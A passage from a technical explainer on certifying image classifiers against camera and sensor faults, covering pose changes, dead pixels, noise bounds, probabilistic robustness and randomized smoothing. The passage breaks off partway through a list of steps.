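The second stage is difficult because it must cover infinitely many camera positions. It relies on a limit to how fast a pixel can change. Suppose a pixel's value changes by at most 0.2 per degree, and the program computes it at every tenth of a degree. Every angle is then within 0.05 degrees of a computed one, so the pixel's value there is within 0.01 of the computed value. Raising an upper bound or lowering a lower bound by a suitable margin makes it valid for the angles in between.

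Linear bounds also preserve part of the connection between pixels, which the MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition discards. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark gives each pixel a separate lower and upper limit over the motion, so the resulting box is full of pictures that no camera position could produce. The motions are also tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, one pixel of these 56-pixel-wide images spans about a degree, so the rotation shifts the picture by roughly 1/4,000 of a pixel, which is less than a loose screw would shift it.

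*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* used its tighter bounds to find systematic weaknesses to viewpoint changes in models from the competition, and practical weaknesses in a runway classifier. These results are useful, but they mostly show that the models need work, rather than that the certificates already cover camera shake.

An older experiment shows how quickly verification gets harder as the range of rotations widens. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) rotated MNIST digits by up to 40 degrees in either direction, split this range into 200 pieces of 0.4 degrees, and enclosed the images from each piece in a box. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces but only 15% of the digits, because a digit is certified only if all of its pieces are proven. The proven pieces are still useful, however, if the camera's mount can't turn beyond the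 angles they cover.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) deals with more realistic errors in the placement of a camera that guides a robot. It allows rotations of up to one degree and displacements of up to one millimetre along each of three axes. But its guarantee is statistical and depends on drawing the camera errors at random from that range, so it doesn't cover every error in it.

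### A few badly wrong pixels

Dead pixels call for an ℓ0 ball. To certify it, a verifier has to allow for every choice of faulty pixels and every value they might take. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion different sets of five pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, avoid going through them one at a time:

1. The program computes a linear lower bound on the gap between the top class and each rival.
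2. For each pixel, it works out the most that changing this pixel could lower the bound, then subtracts the five largest amounts. If the result is above zero for every rival, the proof is complete.
3. If not, it splits the problem. It may assume that one particular pixel is faulty and treat each choice of that pixel as a separate case. Or it may use overlapping groups of pixels, arranged so that every combination it has to consider lies inside at least one group.
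4. It computes new bounds for each case, which are usually tighter because fewer images belong to it, and splits the cases that still fail.
5. When a case has all five positions fixed and still fails, an exact solver either finds a counterexample or rules one out.

For instance, if the gap is at least 2.0 before any change and the five most harmful pixels could lower it by 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap falls by at most 1.9 and stays at or above 0.1. No other set of five pixels could lower it by more than that total, so this one sum covers all 2.4 trillion sets.

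Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, most of them with fewer than 5,000 neurons. They excluded images for which an attack had already found a counterexample. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of the remaining 740 cases (86.6%), while the best earlier tool proved 375. The 740 cases come from eleven networks with 100 images each, and over all 1,100 cases the verified robust accuracy is 58% with five changed pixels and 33% with six. On CIFAR-10, they tried only ten photographs with three changed pixels and proved four.

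These figures apply better to a small industrial sensor than to a large camera. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, a billion times as many as an image of a digit, and classifiers for such photographs are usually far larger.

A dead pixel stays in the same place, so it is often easier to certify against than an attacker who can choose which pixels to change. If a sensor test shows that pixels 310 and 4,077 are dead, the verifier only has to check a box in which those two pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and every other pixel varies by a small ε. This box also contains the mixture of one bad pixel and faint noise everywhere, which lies outside both the ℓ0 ball and the ordinary ℓ∞ ball. The full ℓ0 certificate is still useful for random bit errors and for pixels that may fail later.

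### Sets learned from examples

For errors that have no convenient formula, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed learning the set from pairs of clean and altered photographs in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020). They trained a generator that takes a clean photograph and a list of numbers, called a code, and returns an altered version. The perturbation set is everything the generator returns when the code's ℓ2 length stays below a limit. They tried this with benchmark corruptions and with photographs of the same scene in different lighting.

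Existing certification methods can then work on the code instead of the pixels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) does this for classifiers that operate on generated images. It adds Gaussian noise to the code, takes the majority vote of the classifier's answers, and obtains a radius within which no change to the code alters the result. The length of the noise grows with the number of values, so it is only about 10σ for a code of 100 numbers, compared with 388σ for a full photograph.

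The weak point is the generator, because a certificate covers only what the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce something slightly different. An engineer could keep some photograph pairs out of training, find the generator's closest possible match to each altered photograph in them, and measure the remaining error. If that error is small, a small ball around each generated image could cover it. The set may still leave out faults that are rare or absent in the training pairs.

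Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, start from the opposite side and use the data to determine what the set should exclude. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and estimate these directions by drawing lines from an image to training images of other classes. The threat of a perturbation δ is

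max over unsafe directions u of ⟨δ, u⟩ / g(u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u, counted as 0 if it moves the other way, and g(u) is how far the image can go along u before its true label changes. The new set contains all perturbations whose threat is below a limit.

This works well for random noise, because noise spreads over so many directions that it moves an image only slightly along any one of them. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a length of 31, but its movement along a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.08. Among 10,000 unsafe directions, the largest movement would usually be below 0.4. If the label changes after a distance of 50, the noise's threat is less than 0.01, whereas a perturbation of length 31 aimed along that direction has a threat of 0.62. In an example from Muthukumar and colleagues, noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation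 all have an ℓ∞ size of 240/255 and leave the label unchanged, while another perturbation of the same size changes it.

The proposal doesn't yet provide certificates. Muthukumar and colleagues instead evaluated classifiers on the new set with an adapted attack. There is also a limit to how well any such measure can work, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks images with the right label as closer than images with the wrong one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

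To cover sensor noise, the set only has to contain what the sensor produces, and limits on simple averages exclude many harmful changes. With the example sensor at 1/16 of full light, errors in individual values reach about 37 steps, and an ℓ∞ ball of that size also contains the photograph of the street with the pedestrian erased. But if an engineer divides the photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the average error in each block stays within about four steps in 95% of photographs. Erasing the pedestrian shifts at least one block's average by more than 15 steps, so a set that limits both the block averages and the individual values excludes that change.

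Such limits are linear constraints on the input. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's standard file format couldn't express them until a new version came out in 2026. The proof would still be very hard, because the verifier would have to account for 150,528 separate errors of up to 37 steps each, and the ℓ∞ certificates in the previous section cover at most eight steps, on much smaller pictures.

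### Matching the set to the fault

The argument from the ε-ball carries over to all of these sets. If T(x) is the certified set around a clean image x, and x′ is the image that the model receives, then

P(F(x′) = F(x)) ≥ P(x′ is in T(x)).

The guarantee depends only on whether the perturbed input lies in T(x), not on what caused the change or how small it is. A certificate for brightness shifts of up to 0.1 doesn't cover a slight blur, and an ℓ0 certificate for five pixels doesn't cover a change of one brightness step in each of six pixels.

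Certifying a camera's reading instead of the clean image also requires that the set built around the reading contain the clean image. Brightness shifts meet this requirement because an opposite shift undoes them, except in pixels pushed to pure black or white. Blurring a blurred photograph again won't recover the sharp one, so a set of blurs fails the requirement. A certificate for blurred versions of a test image is still valid evidence about the model, but repeating the calculation on a blurred reading checks a set that leaves out the sharp image.

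| Sensor fault | Suitable set | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | ℓ∞ ball | Width of one brightness step |
| Wrong exposure | Range of brightness shifts, plus a small ball | Largest exposure error |
| Dead pixels in known places | Box in which those pixels take any value | Their positions |
| Bit errors in unknown places | ℓ0 ball | Largest number per image |
| Haze or a film on the lens | Range of mixing values | Loss of contrast |
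| Poor focus or motion blur | Range of blur widths, lengths and angles | Sharpness of a test pattern |
| Loose camera mount | Range of positions and angles | Play in the mount |
| Strong noise in every pixel | No practical set yet | σ at the model's input |

The last row differs from the others because independent noise adds a separate error to each value in the photograph. An engineer therefore can't reduce the problem to a few numbers, as they can reduce a wrong exposure to one.

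## If noise falls outside the ball, does the certificate still tell us anything?

When strong noise affects every pixel, the noisy photograph usually lies outside any ball an engineer can certify, and the certificate alone then implies nothing about its label. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" for every input within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a cat photograph x, and "dog" for everything else. A certificate of radius 0.5 at x is valid, but the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08) moves a photograph of 150,528 values by an ℓ2 distance of about 31, so the classifier labels practically every noisy copy "dog".

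For this classifier, the probability that the label stays the same equals the probability that the noise stays inside the ball, so the earlier bound can't be improved without knowing more about the model. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found a milder case in practice in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. An MNIST network hardened against small ℓ∞ attacks was 78% accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

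### A flat boundary

The simplest further assumption is that the decision boundary is flat. Suppose it lies at an ℓ2 distance r from x, and let u be the direction from x straight towards it, written as a vector of length 1. A perturbation δ changes the label only if it moves the image by more than r along u. That movement is

⟨δ, u⟩ = u₁δ₁ + u₂δ₂ + … + u_dδ_d.

If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this sum is also Gaussian. Its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. Therefore

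P(the label changes) = P(⟨δ, u⟩ > r) = Φ(−r/σ).

With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.08, the boundary is 6.25 standard deviations away, and the label changes for about 2 noisy copies in 10 billion, regardless of the number of pixels. The noise is about 60 times longer than r, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary.

On its own, a certificate of radius 0.5 covers Gaussian noise 95% of the time only up to a σ of 0.33 brightness steps. If we also assume a flat boundary at that distance, the label stays the same 95% of the time up to a σ of 78 steps. A model with 1,000 classes may have 999 flat boundaries around x, but their failure probabilities still add up to at most 2 in 10 million at σ = 0.08.

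An ℓ∞ certificate is less informative here. A flat boundary outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is at least 0.031 away in ℓ2. If the label depends on a single pixel value, the boundary can be that close, and noise with σ = 0.08 then changes the label 35% of the time. If the label depends equally on all 150,528 values, the boundary is at least 12.2 away, and the same noise practically never changes the label.

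### Noise √d times longer than an attack

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a similar result for noise that has a fixed length and a random direction. They compared a linear classifier's average distance to its boundary, ρ, with the average length of random noise it tolerates if the label may change with probability p. For any p below 1/12, that length lies between

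√d · ρ / √(2 ln(2/p)) and √d · ρ / √(1 − 12p).

At p = 1%, the limits are 0.31 and 1.07 times √d · ρ. The Gaussian formula gives 0.43, which falls between them. The formula is comparable because random noise of length η in many dimensions behaves much like Gaussian noise with σ = η/√d.

Their measurements are close to the Gaussian formula's predictions. One experiment used a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary leaves a wide gap between two classes, to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s in images scaled to length 1. The shortest perturbation that changed the label averaged 0.08 in length, while the classifier tolerated random noise of length 0.97, about 12 times as much. The formula predicts a factor of 12 for these 784-pixel images. For CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the lengths were 0.04 and 0.94, and the formula predicts a factor of 24.

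Fawzi and colleagues also give an artificial example that shows why. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and images with a vertical line are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly by adding up all the pixel values, without recognising the lines. A 50 by 50 pixel version adds 0.002 to every pixel in images with a vertical line and subtracts 0.002 from every pixel in the others. An attacker can bring an image to the decision boundary by shifting every pixel by 0.002, about half a brightness step. Independent errors mostly cancel in the sum, so noise needs a σ of about 11 brightness steps to change the label 1% of the time.

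### Errors that don't cancel

A small exposure error can shift every pixel by half a brightness step without any attacker. This shift would make the classifier in the example fail, even though much stronger independent noise would not.

For correlated Gaussian noise, what matters is its standard deviation along u. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of errors varies together, the failure probability for a flat boundary becomes

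Φ(−r / √(uᵀΣu)).

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves bounds for linear classifiers that depend on Σ in the same way. Suppose all 150,528 values in a photograph share one Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one brightness step. If u points towards a uniformly brighter image, the standard deviation along u is about 1.52, so a boundary 0.5 away gives a failure probability of 37%. If the entries of u add up to zero, the shared error does not affect the label.

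An engineer who knows only r therefore can't apply the simple formula to a camera with banding, exposure errors or other shared faults. The direction of the boundary also matters, and it can vary between photographs.

### How flat is flat enough?

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, and a slight curve can matter over the distances that noise covers. Suppose the inputs that the model labels "cat" form a ball of radius R, and the photograph x lies inside it, 0.5 from the surface. If R is 0.5, x is at the centre, as in the counterexample. As R grows, the surface near x becomes flatter.

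Noise of length L moves the photograph almost entirely sideways, and at that distance the surface has curved inwards by about L²/(2R). We subtract this amount from the 0.5 that separates x from the boundary. The next table gives the results for σ = 0.08 and a photograph of 150,528 values. Every row has the same valid certificate.

| Radius R of the "cat" region | How often noise changes the label |
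|---|---|
| 0.5 | Practically always |
| 500 | Practically always |
| 963 | Half the time |
| 2,000 | 6 times in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 8 times in a billion |
| Infinite (flat) | 2 times in 10 billion |

The longest distance between two images, from all black to all white, is 388. A surface with a radius of 500 would therefore curve only gently across the whole range of possible images, but the noise would almost always cross it.

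A ball is an unfavourable case because its surface curves inwards in every direction, and the effects add up. If the boundary curved inwards in only 50 directions, with a radius of 10 in each, it would be only 0.016 closer to the photograph on average. If it curved away from the photograph, failures would be rarer.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this into a theorem about networks. At each point on a boundary, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the boundary's curvature κ as 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls.

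The theorem concerns perturbations restricted to m randomly chosen directions and their combinations. With m = 1 the direction is random, and with m = d an attacker can choose any perturbation. If

κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d),

then the shortest perturbation within those directions that changes the label is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times r. The factor ζ is close to 1 when m is at least a few hundred, but much larger when m = 1. Even ignoring ζ, the condition for one random direction and r = 0.5 requires every fitted ball to have a radius of at least 376,000. This is stricter than the table suggests is necessary, because the theorem has to hold for every possible shape of boundary.

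In tests on four networks, the prediction was fairly accurate for larger values of m. When Fawzi and colleagues restricted the search to a hundredth of the dimensions, the predicted length of the shortest successful perturbation was 10 times r. The measured average was 10.4 times r for two ImageNet networks, and 10.5 and 11.0 times r for smaller networks on digits and CIFAR-10. But a hundredth of an ImageNet photograph's dimensions is still about 1,500 directions, and the search finds the most harmful combination of them. Sensor noise isn't chosen this way, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about it.

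The evidence on curvature is also indirect. Fawzi and colleagues found the boundaries nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where boundaries between different classes met. Such slices can easily miss slight curves that add up over thousands of directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that examine one or two dimensions at a time and proposes a way to measure curvature in many dimensions.

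### Checking the formula against errors in noise

Another way to test whether the boundary is flat is to compare how often noise causes errors on an image with the image's distance from the boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors 1% of the time, a flat boundary must be 2.33σ away. Ford and colleagues found the σ that caused 1% errors for each test image, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to 2.33σ.

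The largest deviation was for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. It made more errors in noise than it would if its decision boundary were flat and as far away as the nearest errors the attack found. Models with useful certified radii have usually been trained for robustness too, so the flat-boundary formula may underestimate their error rates in noise. However, the attack could have missed nearer errors, which would make the deviation look larger than it is.

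An estimate based on errors under noise can also overstate the distance to the nearest error, as one photograph of a panda shows. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary with that class were flat, this rate would put it 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the estimate, but an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

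### Certificates for the noisy copies

A theorem about Gaussian noise gives a guarantee without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. It is analogous to the older isoperimetric theorem in the plane, that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. For Gaussian noise, the shape corresponding to the disc is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

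Let E be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of x falls in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric theorem states that for any distance s,

P(x + δ is within s of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + s/σ),

with equality if E is a half-space. Ford and colleagues use it to show that errors in noise imply adversarial examples. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% means that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The result concerns distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean photograph.

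An engineer can use the theorem in the opposite direction. Suppose the model correctly classifies more than half of the noisy copies of x and has a certificate of radius r at each of these:

1. None of these copies has an error within r, so less than half of all noisy copies are within r of E.
2. By the theorem with s = r, Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ) is then less than one half.
3. Φ is below one half only for negative numbers, so Φ⁻¹(μ) is less than −r/σ.

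The error rate μ is therefore at most Φ(−r/σ), the same figure as for a flat boundary. With r = 2σ it is 2.3%. If a share q of the copies is both correct and certified, the limit becomes Φ(−Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), which gives these maximum error rates:

| Copies correct and certified | r = σ | r = 2σ | r = 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 12% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.05% | 0.000006% |

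The certified radius has to be large compared with σ, but it can be much smaller than the length of the noise. For example, when σ = 0.08 and the noise has a length of 31, a radius of 0.5 is more than six times σ. The counterexample doesn't contradict this, because its noisy copies aren't certified for the answer "cat".

Estimating q takes relatively few noisy copies. If an engineer draws 100 and finds that 80 are correct and certified at r = 4σ, then q is at least 68% with 95% confidence, and the error rate is at most about 4 in a million. To reach the same conclusion without certificates, the engineer would need to test more than 700,000 noisy copies and see no errors.

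The theorem assumes Gaussian errors. If photon noise makes some pixels noisier than others, the theorem still holds with σ set to the largest standard deviation. For correlated errors, σ has to be the largest standard deviation in any direction, which a shared exposure error can make very large. Clipping values at black and white doesn't invalidate the bound, because it never moves two images farther apart. Rounding can move them farther apart, so it needs a separate allowance.

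The number of noisy copies a verifier can certify depends on the model, and a network trained only on clean images may have few certificates in strong noise. Ford and colleagues estimated the distances from noisy copies to the nearest errors for five networks. The median distances were already close to the theorem's limit, so there is little room to increase them.

### What a Lipschitz bound adds

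With a Lipschitz network, an engineer can use the scores themselves instead of counting certificates. Suppose the model answers "cat" when one score f is positive, and f is K-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Let m be the median score over noisy copies of x, so half of the copies score at most m. Every input within a distance s of that half scores at most m + Ks. The isoperimetric theorem then limits how often a score can be higher:

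P(f(x + δ) > m + Ks) ≤ Φ(−s/σ).

The same limit applies to scores below m − Ks. With K = 1 and σ = 0.08, at least 95% of noisy copies score within 0.16 of the median, even though noise of length 31 could change the score by 31. The mean is within about 0.4Kσ of the median, so the scores also stay close to their mean.

This concentration doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the scores may be concentrated around a wrong value. The counterexample shows this too. Its answers come from the score

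f(x′) = 0.5 − ‖x′ − x‖,

which is 1-Lipschitz and gives a valid radius of 0.5 at x. In the noise above, its median is about −30.5, and the score hardly varies from one noisy copy to the next. The score of the clean photograph therefore can't replace a measurement of the median or mean in noise.

If the median m is positive, the probability of a wrong label is at most Φ(−m/(Kσ)). For example, m = 0.3, K = 1 and σ = 0.08 give a bound of about 9 in 100,000. The bound is useless for ordinary networks because K is too large, but it could be useful for networks built with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

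Randomized smoothing can benefit too, because Φ⁻¹ of the top class's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the sensor's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.08. If the correct class would win at least 90% of the votes for half of the sensor's readings, the majority vote is wrong at most about 3 times in 100,000. The certified radius at 90% of the votes is 0.32, about a hundredth of the length of the sensor noise.

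### Passing a noise test is not a certificate

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite inference, that a network that withstands noise will also resist attacks. They trained small networks to distinguish pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19.

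For each correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the model's error increased fastest and moved the image along it in small steps until the label changed or the ℓ2 length of the change reached 5. If this attack succeeded at length a, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii up to 10a. The random columns below give the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes, and all figures are for images not used in training.

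| Images | Attack succeeded | Random, up to 2a | Random, up to 5a | Random, up to 10a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | – | – | 1.4% |

Most of the ImageNet photographs therefore had a small perturbation that changed the label, yet at least 97% of those photographs kept their labels through 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large. A single error makes an image count as a failure, so the failure rate per random perturbation could be far lower than the rates in the table.

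Sutton and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the flat-boundary argument. If the boundary is r away and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius ℓ, the probability of an error is at most

½(1 − r²/ℓ²)^(d/2),

which shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows. For CIFAR-10 and noise of up to 10r, this is about 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 attempts should find an error for at most 0.02% of images. The measured share was 41%. The boundaries may curve, but the attack may also have overestimated r because it tried only one direction per image. If the true distance were half the measured one, a flat boundary would produce at least one error for nearly every image.

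They also show that a gap between the data and the boundary helps hide the weakness. In a simplified model with two classes that touch, random noise of a fixed length causes errors at a rate that doesn't vanish as the number of dimensions grows. If a gap of fixed width separates the classes, the error rate falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, although an attacker needs only a perturbation slightly longer than the distance to the boundary.

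Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods which use random noise to detect or certify robustness need exponentially many samples. This is right about finding a network's nearest error by chance, but less convincing as a criticism of randomized smoothing. Smoothing can get a useful radius from 100,000 samples because it certifies the majority vote rather than searching for rare errors.

For an ordinary network, even an extremely long noise test proves little about the ball. If a flat boundary lies 0.5 from a photograph, the network has about an 80% chance of making no errors in a billion tests with noise at σ = 0.08. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary needs only one perturbation slightly longer than 0.5 to cause an error.

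## For random noise, is a failure probability a better guarantee than a proof about every perturbation?

An error that a billion noise tests fail to find is still a serious weakness for someone who expects attacks. If the only perturbations come from a camera's electronics, the error may not matter, because the camera will probably never produce the noise that triggers it.

Probabilistic robustness measures this directly. For an input x with correct label y, and noise δ with a stated distribution, it is

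P(F(x + δ) = y).

A certificate proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the label, whereas probabilistic robustness is the share of the noise that leaves the label correct. If one noisy copy in a million gets the wrong label, the probabilistic robustness is 0.999999, but no ball containing that copy can be certified. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that for systems without attackers, the risk of a wrong label rarely has to be zero and only needs to stay below an acceptable level. Zhao's definition counts only perturbations inside a norm ball. The formula above has no such limit, so it also applies to noise too strong for any practical certificate.

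### Turning a verifier's bound into a probability

A verifier that uses linear bounds has already done most of the work. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, build on such a verifier as follows:

1. For a box of radius ε around x, the verifier finds a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the model's margin, which here is the score of the predicted class minus that of one rival.
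2. At the clean image, this function has some value μ. A perturbation δ changes it by a₁δ₁ + … + a_dδ_d, where the a's are the function's weights.
3. An ordinary certificate has to allow for every error lowering the sum as much as it can, so it requires μ to be greater than ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).
4. PROVEN assumes instead that the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that they lower the sum by μ or more is then at most exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖²)), where ‖a‖ is the ℓ2 length of the weights.
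5. The program searches for the largest ε at which this probability is acceptable, for example 0.01%.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, and μ is 0.3. The ordinary certificate has a radius of 0.3/7.84, or 0.038. Independent errors mostly cancel in the sum, so PROVEN's radius for a 0.01% failure probability would be 0.25 if the same linear function held that far out. With fewer than 19 equally weighted inputs, the ordinary certificate has the larger radius, so PROVEN offers little for a device with five instruments.

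The measured gains were much smaller. For ReLU networks and the better of two verifiers, letting the guarantee fail on 0.01% of the noise increased the average radius by 10.6% to 78.9%. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius rose from 0.00228 to 0.00264, still less than one brightness step.

The linear function limits the method because it has to stay below the margin throughout the box, and it gets looser as the box grows. For the smallest network, accepting a failure probability of 95% instead of 0.01% would increase the radius by only another 8%, from 0.049 to 0.053. At that radius the linear function is close to zero even at the clean image, so no assumption about the noise can help much.

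Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, with or without correlations, for which the weighted sum is Gaussian. But the linear function is valid only inside the box, and Gaussian noise can leave it. They keep σ below ε/3 so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside, but that figure applies only to a single value. All 784 values of a digit image are within 3σ only 12% of the time, so the resulting probability isn't a strict guarantee. A box of radius 5.3σ would contain all of them 99.99% of the time, and an engineer could add the remaining 0.01% to the failure probability.

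### Testing the network on random draws

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, do without the linear function and test the network itself:

1. Choose a noise distribution, the highest acceptable failure probability p, and an acceptable chance β that the sample is misleading.
2. Draw at least (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1) noisy copies of the input.
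3. Run the network on each copy and record the margin.
4. If no margin is negative, conclude that the failure probability is at most p.

With p = 0.1% and β = 1 in 100,000, this takes about 25,000 copies, whatever the network's size or design. The rule is cautious. If the failure probability were above p, the probability of n correct answers in a row would be below (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to β after only about 11,500 copies.

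To find the largest radius, the program repeats the test with larger and smaller boxes. Anderson and Sojoudi compared the results with PROVEN's for digit classifiers, at a failure probability of 0.1%:

| Layers × neurons per layer | Ordinary certificate | PROVEN | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.35 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.61 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.65 |
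| 4 × 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.57 |

For these ReLU networks, the sampled radii are 7 to 44 times as large as PROVEN's, a gain Anderson and Sojoudi describe as nearly 50-fold. For linear classifiers, where PROVEN's linear function is exact, the sampled radius is only about 1.6 times as large. These results support their view that methods designed for the worst case are a poor starting point for random noise.

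The two radii cover different kinds of noise, though. PROVEN's radius holds for any independent, symmetric noise within the box, including noise whose every error is at its limit. The sampled radius holds only for noise spread evenly over a box of exactly that size, so it doesn't cover weaker noise of the same kind. In 784 dimensions, a box 10% narrower takes up less than one part in 10³⁵ of the larger box's volume, so the model could in principle misclassify everything in the smaller box and still pass. It would be strange for a network to cope with strong noise but not weak noise, but unlike an ordinary certificate, the sampling test doesn't rule that out.

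The experiments with both methods considered only one randomly chosen rival class, but with sampling, an engineer can count every wrong label without extra computation. Each box tried has its own chance β of a misleading sample, so a search with 20 steps could be wrong with probability up to 20β.

### The noise test inside randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing already includes a test of this kind. If A is the correct label, the lower bound on p_A is also a lower bound on the base classifier f's probabilistic robustness to the added noise.

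One sample therefore supports two guarantees. With σ = 0.25 and a bound of 0.99, f labels at least 99% of the noisy copies correctly, and the smoothed classifier gives the same label throughout an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.58. On an ImageNet photograph, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 97, nearly 170 times that radius.

A better formula can't close that gap. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than the radius, there is a base classifier with the same p_A whose majority vote changes under that perturbation. Covering more perturbations would require knowing more about f than p_A.

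Zhao doesn't count smoothing as research on probabilistic robustness, because its purpose is to find a safe radius. But an engineer who cares only about noise can run the same program with the sensor's σ and stop before computing the radius. The result applies to the network f itself, so the deployed system runs f once per image, without voting.

A noise test has to start from a clean image. A certificate at a camera's noisy reading guarantees that the unknown clean image gets the same label if it lies within the radius, but a failure probability estimated around that reading gives no such guarantee. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and noise pushes 1% of readings across it. If an engineer adds fresh noise to one of those readings, typically about 63% of the copies will also get the wrong label, so the test will seem to support the error.

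### Three million draws for one in a million

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws of noise is about e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is 3. So n draws without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million draws for each input, and a single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

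Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for 100,000 draws on an ImageNet photograph. At that speed, 3 million draws take 55 minutes, and testing 10,000 photographs at 3 million draws each takes more than a year. Newer hardware is faster, but the number of draws stays the same.

Testing the average failure rate over all images, with one noisy copy of each of 3 million photographs, takes much less computation. But an average of one in a million could mean that the model fails half the time on one photograph in 500,000. The average is not much use if that photograph shows a scene that a fixed camera records all day.

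Zhao also describes adaptive multi-level splitting, a shortcut for estimating the probability of rare errors. The program finds noisy copies with a lower margin than most, varies them to find even lower margins, and multiplies together the proportions of copies that pass each stage. If one copy in ten passes at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. Anderson and Sojoudi object that the version first used for neural networks has no formal guarantee.

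*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues for studying the worst case because random testing takes too many trials to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a search for the worst case may find it. Such a rare failure can matter even without an attacker, since a thousand cameras running at 30 frames a second would produce it about every nine hours.

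### Are the errors that attacks find typical?

A search for the worst case can also find errors that random noise would practically never cause. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) examines how often this happens. In one experiment with ResNet-50, a standard photo classifier, Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted the image as a failure if any of them changed the label. Attacks of the same size still caused far more failures, except at large ε.

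The comparison favors the attacks in one respect, because Rossolini produces ℓ∞ noise by scaling Gaussian noise until its largest error equals ε. At ε = 8/255, a typical error is then only about 1.7 brightness steps, while an attack can change every value by eight. The test is still relevant to cameras because the example sensor's noise in full light is close to 1.7 steps.

Rossolini then measured how much of the noise around an attack also causes errors. This "directional perturbation risk" is the result of four steps:

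1. Run an attack and record the direction v of its perturbation, as a vector of ℓ2 length 1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 per value, and add κ times v.
3. Rescale the result to the size of the attack.
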